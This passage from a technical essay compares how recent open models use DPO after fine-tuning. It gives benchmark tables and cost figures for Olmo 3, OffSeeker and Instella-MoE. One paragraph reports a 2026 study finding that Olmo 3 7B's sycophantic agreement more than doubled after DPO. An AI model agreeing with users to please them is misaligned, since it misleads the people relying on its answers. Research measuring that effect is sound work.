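Several open models from 2025 and 2026 still use DPO, usually after fine-tuning and often before reinforcement learning. The entries for SmolLM3, LFM2 and Nemotron 3 are based on Lambert's lecture.

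| Model | Date | Use of preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | DPO on written-out reasoning, after fine-tuning |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | Length-normalised DPO on partly fresh answers, before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | DPO between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | DPO combined with a related loss in one offline stage, on answers scored by a reward model |
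| Instella-MoE | September 2026 | DPO after fine-tuning, on pairs made for Olmo 3 |

Ai2's Olmo 3, which comes in 7- and 32-billion-parameter sizes, is the most fully documented of these. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that reasons at length before answering. For its DPO stage, Qwen3 32B wrote all the preferred answers and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote all the rejected ones. The researchers didn't compare individual answers because they relied on the larger model being better overall.

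Further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's answers made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO improved it when the same kind of answer was paired with a much poorer one. The model had apparently learned what it could from imitation, but could still learn from the difference between good and bad reasoning. DPO can therefore improve a policy using answers that it no longer benefits from imitating, even if the policy wrote none of them. Much of the earlier fine-tuning data came from QwQ-32B, a model related to Qwen3 32B, so the preferred answers may have resembled Olmo 3's own. The researchers also found that stopping DPO early was important.

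The 7-billion-parameter model's scores show how much each stage added:

| | Fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |

The reinforcement learning stage used about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Programs checked answers where they could, and a language model judged the rest. This resembles the second stage of RLHF, with an AI judge in place of a reward model fitted to preference pairs. Most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 had already come from DPO, though the order of the stages may have affected how much each could add.

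Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning and saw no over-optimisation. They describe removing it as common practice and cite GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight model, among other examples. The coverage theorems rely on the penalty for RLHF's guarantee, but they concern learned rewards. The penalty matters less when a program checks answers correctly, because the program stays accurate however far the policy drifts, while an AI judge may become less accurate.

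After a longer run of reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 overtook Qwen3 32B, the model that wrote its preferred answers, on some checkable tests. It scored 78.1 to Qwen's 70.9 on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems and 68.1 to 37.3 on IFBench, another test of following precise instructions. It remained behind on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (83.3 to 90.2), and on AlpacaEval 2 (69.1 to 75.6). The final scores don't show how much DPO and reinforcement learning each contributed.

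DPO on such pairs can also generalise beyond their content in ways nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with users to please them) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the pairs from a strong and a weak Qwen model raised the rate more than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model.

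The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a different problem with the same Olmo 3 reasoning data. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. DPO at first lowered its benchmark accuracy below that of the fine-tuned model, although the same recipe had not done so with a conventional network. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance work between the parts, DPO improved helpfulness without harming reasoning. Without that fix, the run might have looked like evidence that DPO generalises badly.

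### A research agent trained without online reinforcement learning

*OffSeeker* lists the Chinese models Kimi K2 (Moonshot) and Tongyi DeepResearch (Alibaba) as combining offline and online training. The list does not show whether the offline part included DPO or what supplied the online rewards. The OffSeeker agent, which has 8 billion parameters and searches the web to answer hard questions, is evidence against the need for online training.

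OffSeeker's developers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 records of successful searches by stronger models. The fine-tuned model then made several attempts at each new task, and another language model scored them. The developers paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave up to four preference pairs per task and 21,000 in total. Much like the pairs in the first round of iterative DPO, these pairs added new judgements of the model's own attempts. OffSeeker therefore shows that an agent can improve without continual sampling, but not that it can improve from other models' answers alone.

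WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, beat OffSeeker on three of six benchmarks and lost on the other three. For three agents, the paper's results also include scores before and after the final training stage, which make it possible to calculate the gains in points:

| | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE | XBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker, 8B, with DPO | 3.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
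| DeepDive, 9B, with reinforcement learning | – | −0.6 | 0.7 | – | 3.0 |
| WebSailor-v2, 30B, with reinforcement learning | 8.1 | 15.8 | 10.9 | 6.7 | – |

OffSeeker had most of its ability after fine-tuning, and DPO then added steady but small gains. Reinforcement learning added little to DeepDive and a great deal to WebSailor-v2. WebSailor-v2 is larger and was trained on different data, so its bigger gains may not come from the training method.

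### Cost, engineering and shared habits

Online training is expensive for agents because every attempt uses outside services. When OffSeeker's developers measured this over 50 steps of GRPO, web searches cost about $350, each step took 20 to 30 minutes, and bursts of requests risked exceeding the services' limits. Offline training needs searches only to collect its data. At the same price of $1 per thousand searches, collecting 33,000 records with about 11 tool calls each would cost up to roughly $370, so the saving comes from reusing the records in later runs.

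A DPO run for Olmo 3 used 64 GPUs for at most 18 hours, while the extended reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1 used 224 GPUs for 21 days. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, the DPO run cost at most $2,300 and the reinforcement learning run about $226,000. Ai2 still paid for the longer run because scores kept improving. But a developer can test dozens of datasets with DPO for the price of one long reinforcement learning run, and those extra attempts alone may produce a better DPO model.

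Engineering also influences which method developers use. Lambert (2024), in *Life after DPO*, predicted that DPO models would outnumber all others for two reasons unrelated to how well the models generalise: the method is simple to implement, and it works with existing software for training on many machines.

The recipes are also not independent of one another. Lambert co-authored the Zephyr, Tulu 2, Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 papers, Tulu 2 adopted Zephyr's recipe, and Instella-MoE reused Olmo 3's data. The models' success may partly reflect one group of researchers refining a method they know well.

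In his more recent lecture, Lambert hypothesises that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to use methods with higher peak performance. Laboratories with more engineers usually also have better data, larger models and more computing power, so the strength of their models would not by itself show that reinforcement learning generalises better.
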